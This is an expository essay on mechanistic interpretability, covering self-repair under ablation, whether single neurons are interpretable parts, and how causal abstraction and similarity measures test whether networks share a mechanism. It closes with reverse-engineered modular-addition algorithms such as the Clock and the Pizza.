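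Even people who expect to find circuits disagree about where one ends and the next begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from a Darwinian picture in which training selects some circuits over others, but came to think that it assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as a circuit. The author now suggests looking for things that training selects together. This problem affects schemas at every scale, because whatever fills a role in a schema must have boundaries.

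### When other components take over

Researchers usually test a localisation by ablation, but the rest of the network can compensate for the damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues measured this self-repair in the language model Chinchilla 7B on a factual recall task. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

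Some layers had a large direct effect but a small total effect. Part of the difference came from later attention layers, which compensated for the ablated layer. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer and lowered it less after the ablation. Compensation typically restored about 70 per cent of the original output. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random components during training and so encourages backup routes.

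We can build self-repair into network A. Call its usual output $y$, and add a later unit that reads $y$, so that the final output is

$$y - 2\,\text{ReLU}(y - 1).$$

On the four XOR cases, $y$ is at most 1, so the new unit stays inactive. The table gives the values on the input (1, 1).

| Ablated | Unit 2 | $y$ | Backup unit | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
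| Unit 2 and backup | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Unit 2 does all the cancelling in the intact network, but ablating it alone changes nothing, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant. According to the schema for network A, holding the canceller at zero would raise the output to 2. In this network, that prediction holds if the canceller is both units together but fails if it is unit 2 alone.

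Self-repair therefore counts against schemas that assign each role to a single component, but much less against schemas that allow backup components. It can also reveal a role that a schema has left out. In Chinchilla, the late MLP layers were already suppressing the leading answer before the ablation, so they were not spare copies of the ablated layer, and a schema that omitted this suppression would be incomplete. But if researchers add a backup whenever an ablation has little effect, no result can refute their schema. They should predict before the ablation which components will compensate, then ablate those as well.

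Multiple realisation raises a broader objection. A network can produce the same behaviour with different patterns of activation and different computations, so it may be a mistake to identify the behaviour with any one set of parts. This is a serious problem for the claim that a particular circuit *is* the mechanism. Variety alone does not refute a schema, because a schema allows different parts to fill the same role, but the computations must still share an organisation. If a model sometimes recalls a memorised sum and sometimes calculates it, a description that covers both will contain little more than the fact that the model gives the right answer.

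Large models probably combine sophisticated mechanisms with memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw this conclusion from a review of the field in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. One behaviour may then need several schemas and an account of when each applies.

### Whether single neurons can be the parts

For several years, schemas with neurons as their parts looked unpromising because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons represents each feature by a combination of neurons, so unrelated features share neurons. Many researchers turned to features that a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations, though these features can change when someone retrains the autoencoder.

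In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. He now thinks the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. These responses support the V-shape label with evidence beyond the two original examples.

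Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Architecture also affects how many neurons are easy to interpret. Almost none in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a modified architecture with the same size and training data.

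For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is regarded as a single thing.

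Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure and the newer 90 per cent are not directly comparable. A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata randomly sampled 500 of its neurons and now estimates that about 70 per cent have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but a different definition of "one main meaning" could change the figure much more.

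Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds that definition too loose and thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers who understand some of what a neuron does cannot be sure they understand all of it, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with another. For schemas, this worry matters more than his objection to the definition, because schemas have to describe how parts work together.

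In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address part of this worry by studying neurons within circuits. They traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Most neurons had either one kind of role or one that mattered far more than the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those blocks on every pass raised the model's prediction error (its loss) by only 2.9 per cent.

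That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. A schema with one role per neuron would soon become unmanageable, even if every neuron were readable.

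Grouping neurons by what they contribute may help identify parts that a schema can name. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" in response to seemingly unrelated prompts, some about who wrote the fourth Gospel and others about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. Such a group could fill one role in a schema even though no member fills it alone.

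None of this shows whether the same neurons would appear in another training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) treats how much mechanisms recur across models as a basic open question, which cannot be answered by auditing one trained model. Both units of network B are perfectly readable, but network A has no counterpart to either.

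## How to tell that two networks share a mechanism

To say that network A has no counterpart to B's units, we need a standard for what counts as a counterpart. Attention heads in two language models might do the same job at different depths, or appear at the same point in training but do different jobs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which a claim about one model might also hold for another. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells in different brains by their gene expression, activity over time and connections.

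The table applies Trott's sample claims to a simple kind of attention head that attends to the previous token. The claims are illustrations rather than findings.

| Axis | Sample claim about several models |
|---|---|
| Functional | Each model has heads that attend to the previous token. |
| Developmental | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training. |
| Positional | They lie about halfway through each model's layers. |
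| Relational | Heads in the next layer use their output to continue repeated sequences. |
| Configurational | Their weights always fall in the same region of weight space. |

Trott treats function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott suggests one functional criterion, that knocking out each circuit changes the two models' behaviour in similar ways. In the "ABABA" example, induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier "A". These heads correspond across models on four of the axes, but Trott knows of no work that has checked the configurational axis.

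A mechanism schema needs the functional and relational axes because it describes what each part does and how the parts affect one another. Position matters only because a part has to come before the parts that use its output. Two networks can develop the same mechanism at different times, and reordering or rescaling units moves a network through weight space without changing its mechanism. Timing and position can still help a researcher find parts that might fill a given role in another network, though timing was more consistent than position in Trott's study of retrained Pythia models.

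Claims about function also need causal evidence. As Trott acknowledges, the Pythia study measured only where heads attend, which does not by itself establish what they do.

### Causal abstraction, step by step

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test functional and relational claims. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes the schema as a small causal model, matches its variables to parts of the network, makes corresponding changes in both the model and the network, and compares the results.

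Take a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or both differ. With 0s and 1s for objects, a causal model of one solution has three variables besides the inputs:

- $S_1$ is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$, and 0 otherwise.
- $S_2$ is 1 if $x_3 = x_4$, and 0 otherwise.
- $T$, the answer, is 1 if $S_1 = S_2$, and 0 otherwise.

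The model also specifies what happens when someone overrides a variable. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), $S_1$ is 1, $S_2$ is 0 and the answer is 0, but holding $S_2$ at 1 changes the answer to 1.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network for this task, which we can call P. Its first hidden layer consists of two copies of network B's hidden layer, one for each pair of inputs. We can build another network, Q, from two copies of network A's hidden layer. Each network combines its units for the first pair into a number $d_1$, which is 1 when the pair differs and 0 when it matches:

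$$\text{P: } d_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$\text{Q: } d_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Both networks obtain $d_2$ from $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the same way. Their later layers are identical and compute

$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2) + \text{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1) - 0.99\,\text{ReLU}(d_1) - 0.99\,\text{ReLU}(d_2)\big).$$

An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no. If only one pair differs, $y$ is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both differ, the total inside the outer ReLU is −1.98, so $y$ is 0.

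The next step is to choose an alignment map, which assigns a group of units to each variable in the causal model and gives a rule for translating the units' activations into a value of that variable. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), researchers know the rules for inputs and outputs in advance but have to discover the rest by experiment. In both P and Q, we can align $S_1$ with the two units that read the first pair. In P, $S_1$ is 1 when their activations are equal. In Q, $S_1$ is 1 when the activations are (0, 0) or (2, 1), and 0 when they are (1, 0). The alignment for $S_2$ works the same way.

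Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment of this kind consists of ignoring some variables, grouping others and merging some of their values. Here we ignore the second hidden layer, group the first-layer units into pairs, and treat (0, 0) and (2, 1) in Q as the same value. These operations define precisely what it means to leave detail out of a schema.

The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a matching change in the causal model. The researcher copies activations from the network's run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base. The table shows an intervention that copies $S_1$ from the source.

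| | Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | Base, with $S_1$ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model: $S_1$, $S_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Causal model: answer | No | No | Yes |
| P: first-layer units | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| P: output | 0.01 (no) | 0.01 (no) | 0 (yes) |
| Q: first-layer units | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Q: output | 0.01 (no) | 0.01 (no) | 0 (yes) |

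The answer is not "yes" for either the base or the source, but the causal model predicts "yes" for their combination, and both networks output "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions with matching answers}}{\text{all interventions tested}}$$

There are 16 possible inputs, so $S_1$ and $S_2$ each have 256 combinations of base and source. P and Q score 100 per cent, because their later layers depend on the inputs only through $d_1$ and $d_2$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network for a version with three shapes and 81 inputs. They checked by computer that it agrees with the causal model in every case, including the 531,441 that combine a base with a separate source for each intermediate variable. If the base and source were always the same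 input, no intervention would change anything, and the score would measure only agreement in behaviour.

An alignment can fail because the chosen units do not determine the variable's value, or because later layers also depend on other units. Aligning $S_1$ with only the first unit of P fails for the first reason. That unit is 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), so no rule can recover $S_1$ from it. The first unit of Q does determine $S_1$, because its activations of 0, 1 and 2 always correspond to "same", "different" and "same". But aligning $S_1$ with this unit alone fails for the second reason. Copying only this unit leaves the unit that cancels the excess at its old value, and the network then agrees with the causal model in only 184 of 256 cases, or about 72 per cent.

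An exact abstraction has to get the intermediate values right as well as the answers. In symbols, for a network $N$ and causal model $H$,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. Here $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the model's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the model. Changing the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the change and running the model.

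Two networks share the mechanism described by a causal model $H$ if $H$ abstracts both, each under its own alignment. The model needs intermediate variables, because one that links the inputs directly to the output would fit any two networks with the same behaviour. Imperfect scores need careful interpretation, because two networks could each agree with $H$ on 90 per cent of interventions but fail on different ones.

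### What it takes to implement a computation

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to address the older philosophical question of when a physical system, such as a brain, implements an algorithm. Trained networks rarely have units as neatly arranged as those in P. In a network trained on the pairs task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched $S_1$ and $S_2$, but they found matches after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation, and the researcher then patches directions instead of single neurons.

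A translation redescribes a network in new variables without losing information, and a rotation is one example. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose the principle "No Computation without Abstraction", which holds that a system implements a computation only if the computation's causal model abstracts some translation of the system. Networks from two training runs may therefore implement the same computation even if each needs a different rotation to reveal it.

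But some translations seem too permissive. One of their examples is a circuit, R, with two intermediate gates. One gate computes $S_1$. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No gate computes $S_2$, but we can infer it from the two gates, since it is 1 exactly when they agree. A translation can therefore turn R into the three-variable model. But to mimic holding $S_1$ at 1, a researcher has to fix the first gate at 1 and also rewrite the second so that it depends only on $x_3$ and $x_4$.

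Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that R implements the algorithm, including the comparison of the second pair, because these complicated changes control R as the model predicts. They also recognise the strong intuition that it does not, and they trace this intuition to another purpose of explanation, predicting what a system will do with new inputs. Suppose a child passes the test with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares each pair separately, we would expect success when arrows replace the faces, provided that the child can tell up from down. A system that worked like R would have no separate comparison of the second pair to reuse on the arrows.

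They argue that for such predictions, the translation should use parts that are native to how the system works. They cite evidence that causal variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. The maps need some restriction in any case, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unrestricted maps, almost any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it.

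### Comparing activations directly

Measures of representational similarity, unlike causal abstraction, don't require a researcher to propose a causal model first. The researcher gives two networks the same inputs, records their activations and calculates how closely they match. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network. Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that best aligns one set of activations with the other. These measures don't depend on the order of the units, so they are convenient for comparing training runs.

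Comparisons of activations can miss a shared mechanism. Network P's first-layer units have the same activations for the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) but different ones for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Network Q's first-layer units have the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but different ones for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The best linear prediction of Q's first unit from P's first layer explains none of that unit's variation, although both networks implement the three-variable model perfectly. Their activations are identical in the second hidden layer, so the result also depends on which layer is compared.

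Similarity measures can also give a high score to networks that compute different things. If we change one of network B's outgoing weights from 1 to −1, the hidden activations stay the same on every input, so every measure gives the original and changed networks a perfect similarity score. But the output is now $x_1 - x_2$ or its negative instead of XOR. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) find both kinds of mismatch in two-layer linear networks, which they could analyse mathematically. They also find that networks whose function is robust to noise in the weights have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task.

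*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as functionally similar if a given kind of predictor could use them equally well to predict an output. Because it uses "functional" in this sense, its conclusion that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity seems to conflict with the point above. Network B and its altered version meet the paper's definition, since someone could retrain the outgoing weights of either to compute XOR, but that does not mean that the two networks use their information in the same way.

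Stitching involves more of the network because it feeds one model's activations through a learned map into the later layers of another. It is still a weak test of shared mechanism, since researchers have successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks, according to work cited in *Model Alignment Search* (2025). The paper recommends maps that work in both directions and a measure of success that depends at least partly on the networks' function.

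Similarity scores also include activity that later layers don't use. If P and Q each had a hundred extra units that copied the inputs but had outgoing weights of zero, RSA would score their first layers as almost identical. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that the measures often conflict. Its benchmark tests whether a measure separates models with different architectures or training methods while grouping matched ones. This is a sensible check, but networks trained in the same way can still have different mechanisms.

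### Interpretive equivalence

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) combines similarity with interventions to find out whether two networks share an interpretation that nobody has yet written down. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a network's circuit, and an implementation as any circuit that the interpretation abstracts. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

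Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples them:

1. Make variants of both networks by changing components that do not affect the behaviour under study. Each variant should keep the original's interpretation.
2. Take two variants of the first network and one of the second. Score 1 if the first network's two variants are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to the second network's variant. Otherwise score 0.
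3. Repeat the comparison with the networks' places exchanged.
4. Do this $n$ times, add the scores to get $s$, and calculate $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

The similarity measure is how well a linear map can turn each set of activations into the other. If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variants only about half the time. The two scores in a round then add up to 1 on average, and Congruity is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, the two scores add up to 2 in every round, and Congruity is 0.

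Sun and Toneva also prove bounds on the distance between two interpretations, $d_{\text{interp}}$. This is the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. Writing $d_{\text{repr}}$ for the difference between the two networks' representations, the bounds are

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta.$$

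$\Delta$ bounds the difference between the networks' outputs, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ allow for hidden layers that do not correspond linearly to the output. $L$ limits how sharply a representation can change when the circuit changes slightly, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the representation. Each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation.

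The lower bound means that very different representations rule out close interpretations, as long as the error terms are small. The upper bound means that similar representations guarantee close interpretations only when each $\kappa$ is small too. An abstract schema has many dissimilar implementations, so its $\kappa$ is large and the guarantee is weak. A further result involving the same quantities indicates that Congruity's comparisons should separate two different interpretations unless the implementations of one are widely scattered or an implementation of the other happens to lie close by.

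In the first case study, Sun and Toneva knew in advance which networks shared an algorithm. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six algorithms as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each with two to six layers. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it reflected degrees of similarity. However, they had trained the variants to match the original program under interchange interventions. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and networks that learn the same algorithm through ordinary training may be less alike.

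The second study used trained language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier circuit analyses had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one throughout the Pythia family. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by patching attention heads outside the circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier analyses, though differences in architecture and training data between the families could also account for some of the gap. Two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models, for which Sun and Toneva had only a tentative explanation.

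They also compared two tasks within GPT-2, labelling parts of speech and predicting the next token. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was no higher than for all tokens.

Congruity does not reveal what the shared interpretation is, so researchers still have to interpret at least one of the networks. If a small and a large model score highly, they could interpret the small one and apply the result to the large one. Sun and Toneva add that the level of detail compared depends entirely on how the researcher makes the variants. They prove that researchers have to fix some level, because otherwise any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent.

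### Passing one test and failing another

Two networks can pass one of these tests and fail another, in several combinations.

| Pair | Same outputs on the task | One causal model fits both | Similar hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Yes | Yes | Not in the first layer |
| P and R | Yes | Only after a complicated translation | No |
| B and B with one outgoing weight reversed | No | No | Identical |

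The congruity score for P and Q would depend on which changes are permitted. Every first-layer unit in both networks affects the output, so variants made by changing only idle components would leave those layers unchanged. Each network would always be closer to its own variants, and the score would be 0. If researchers could also replace one way of detecting a difference with another, they could turn P into Q, and the two would count as implementations of the same interpretation.

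We can also distinguish P from Q with a more detailed causal model that splits the calculation of $S_1$ into adding the inputs and cancelling any excess over 1, as in the schema for network A. This model fits Q but not P. Anyone who says that P and Q share a mechanism therefore has to specify the causal model. The three-variable model is enough to explain why both networks answer yes when both pairs differ.

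It does not explain what P and Q do with fractions, where they inherit the difference between B and A. On the input (½, ½, 0, 0), P correctly answers yes and Q answers no. Interchange interventions use only activations that a network reaches on the tested inputs, so a perfect score on 0s and 1s could not have revealed this difference.

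## Reverse-engineered small networks: modular addition and group operations

We built networks P and Q by hand, so we knew in advance which causal model they shared. Nobody knows this in advance about trained networks. We can get closest with small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, where researchers have tried to work out the whole computation from the weights. The best-studied task is addition modulo a number $p$, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and keeping the remainder after dividing by $p$. Hours on a clock add this way with $p = 12$, so 10 plus 3 gives 1.

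The network receives $a$ and $b$, gives each of the $p$ possible answers a score called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit. With $p = 59$ there are only 3,481 possible inputs, so a researcher can run all of them. The weights are easy to inspect too, because the network learns a separate list of numbers, an embedding, for each input number. If these lists are the rows of a table, each column shows how one coordinate changes as the input goes from 0 to 58. A Fourier transform splits such a sequence into waves of different frequencies, and a handful of waves often accounts for nearly all of it. When Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with $p = 113$, each network's few frequencies explained on average more than 99 per cent of the variation in the embeddings of simple networks and 95 per cent in those of transformers.

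Networks trained on such tasks often show "grokking", where they memorise the training examples early and much later, quite suddenly, start getting new examples right. Researchers usually analyse them after this change, when there is a general method to find.

### The Clock algorithm

Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer trained on this task and found a method that others later named the Clock. Let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, where the frequency $k$ is a whole number. The algorithm has three steps:

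1. Place $a$ and $b$ on a circle, at the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The network represents each point by its cosine and sine.
2. Add the angles by multiplying these coordinates. The product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines is $\cos w_k(a+b)$, and a similar formula gives the sine.
3. Give each candidate answer $c$ a score of $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

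The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. Two training runs can therefore use the same algorithm with different frequencies. Take $p = 11$, $a = 4$ and $b = 9$, so the right answer is 2. Suppose one run ends with frequencies 1 and 3, another ends with 2 and 5, and each network gives its two frequencies equal weight.

| Candidate answer | Score with frequencies 1 and 3 | Score with frequencies 2 and 5 |
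|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| 5 or 10 | 0.27 | −1.61 |
| 6 or 9 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 7 or 8 | −1.61 | 0.70 |

Both runs output 2, but they rank the wrong answers differently. The runners-up are 1 and 3 in the first run, and 7 and 8 in the second. Someone who had studied only the first run might try to disable the second by removing frequency 3, but the second run has no component at that frequency.

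The two columns contain the same six numbers in a different order. If $a + b = c$ modulo 11, then $2a + 2b = 2c$, so renaming every number as its double leaves the task unchanged. The second run treats each number as the first run treats its double. Doubling turns frequencies 1 and 3 into 2 and 6, and with $p = 11$ a cosine of frequency 6 takes the same values as one of frequency 5. Other choices of frequency, such as 1 and 2, can differ by more than a renaming, because renaming cannot change the size of the right answer's lead. With frequencies 1 and 2, the nearest wrong answers would score 1.26, so the right answer would lead by only 0.74 instead of 1.30.

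### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a closely related network solves the task in another way. Their network had constant attention, meaning that it weighted the two inputs equally whatever they were, so its attention layer could not multiply anything. It still placed $a$ and $b$ on circles, but then took the average of the two points:

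$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and finding the answer means finding the right slice, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

The average points along half the angle that the network needs, and a negative factor in front flips it to the opposite side of the circle. Absolute values can correct both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is never more than about 0.17 away from $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value, as network B does when it outputs $|x_1 - x_2|$. The resulting score is

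$$\big|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues prove that such a factor is unavoidable when a network combines the cosines and sines of the two inputs linearly and treats the inputs alike, because two opposite points on a circle average to its centre, which has no direction.

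In the example, 4 and 9 are five steps apart on a circle of eleven numbers, which is nearly opposite. A Pizza network with frequencies 1 and 3 would multiply its two scores by 0.14 and 0.42, so the right answer would score 0.56 instead of 2.00. For the inputs 1 and 1, which have the same sum, both factors are 1 and the right answer would score 2.00. The frequencies also affect which pairs are hard. With frequencies 2 and 5, the factors for 4 and 9 are 0.96 and 0.65, and the right answer would score 1.61. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

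The angle-doubling step of this account was originally close to a grey box in Darden and colleagues' sense. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the 2023 study had confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for every input. To explain how the neurons double the angle, they describe the MLP as performing numerical integration, which approximates an integral by adding up many small contributions.

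### Telling the two apart

Clock and Pizza networks can both reach perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues used two other measurements to distinguish them. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score of an answer responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. A Pizza network depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect. A Clock network multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among inputs with the same difference $a - b$, divided by its spread over all inputs. It is low when the difference largely determines the score.

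| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row comes from an intervention in which the team deleted everything from the embeddings except selected circles and reran the network. With one circle left, the constant-attention network was right on only 32.8 per cent of inputs, and it failed completely at particular values of $a - b$. The standard network's accuracy did not vary with $a - b$. When the team isolated circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The intervention is the most persuasive of these results because the Pizza schema predicts which inputs will fail.

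"The Clock and the Pizza" introduces an attention rate, $\alpha$, to find out what makes a network learn the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The network uses its normal attention when $\alpha = 1$, constant attention when $\alpha = 0$, and a mixture in between. Networks with low rates tended to become Pizzas and those with high rates Clocks. The boundary was fairly sharp and lay at a higher rate in wider networks. The paper suggests this is because extra width makes the linear layers more powerful, while each attention weight is still a single number. There may also be hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

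The results so far concern a minority of networks. Of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy on held-out data, only 34 per cent had circular embeddings. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. The embeddings of the other networks included lines and more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study. This evidence falls well short of showing that every training run ends in a Clock or a Pizza.

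### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. The two had looked like a counterexample to universality because small changes to one architecture produced different algorithms on identical data.

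Their argument starts from individual neurons. A "simple neuron" has one frequency $f$ and two preferred inputs, $s_A$ and $s_B$. With $n$ for the modulus, its activation before the ReLU is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(a - s_A)}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f(b - s_B)}{n},$$

and its outgoing weight to each answer $c$ is proportional to $\cos(2\pi f(c - s_A - s_B)/n)$. With $f = 1$ and $n = 11$, a neuron that prefers 4 and 9 responds most strongly to those inputs and adds most to the score of 2, followed by 1 and 3.

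At other frequencies, different numbers count as neighbours. A neuron with frequency 3 responds most strongly to 2, then to 6 and 9, because a step of 4 moves it a net one eleventh of a cycle along its wave. For any frequency that shares no factor with the modulus, the right step is the number that, multiplied by the frequency, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. Here the step is 4, since 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 more than 11. If we relabel the numbers by counting in these steps, every simple neuron looks like one of frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues found that, after relabelling, neurons from a Clock, a Pizza and a plain MLP had activations of much the same shape.

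An exact coset here is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some factor of the modulus. With a modulus of 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and the other multiples of 6, which form an exact coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so a neuron can only respond similarly to numbers that are close together in its own ordering. A run of these neighbours is called an approximate coset.

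The Chinese Remainder Theorem shows how cosets can identify a number. A number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 must be 14, because the two cosets share no other number in that range. On the new account, networks do something similar with approximate cosets. For each frequency in our two runs, the next table lists the answers with scores above zero, in the order of that frequency's steps.

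| Run | Frequency | Step | Answers with positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, **2**, 3, 4 |
| First | 3 | 4 | 5, 9, **2**, 6, 10 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 1, 7, **2**, 8, 3 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 6, 4, **2**, 0, 9 |

In each run, 2 is the only number on both lists. But the analogy with the theorem is loose, because the network adds scores instead of intersecting sets. If a run used frequencies 1 and 2, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would all be on both lists, and the network would still output 2 because the cosines are highest at 2.

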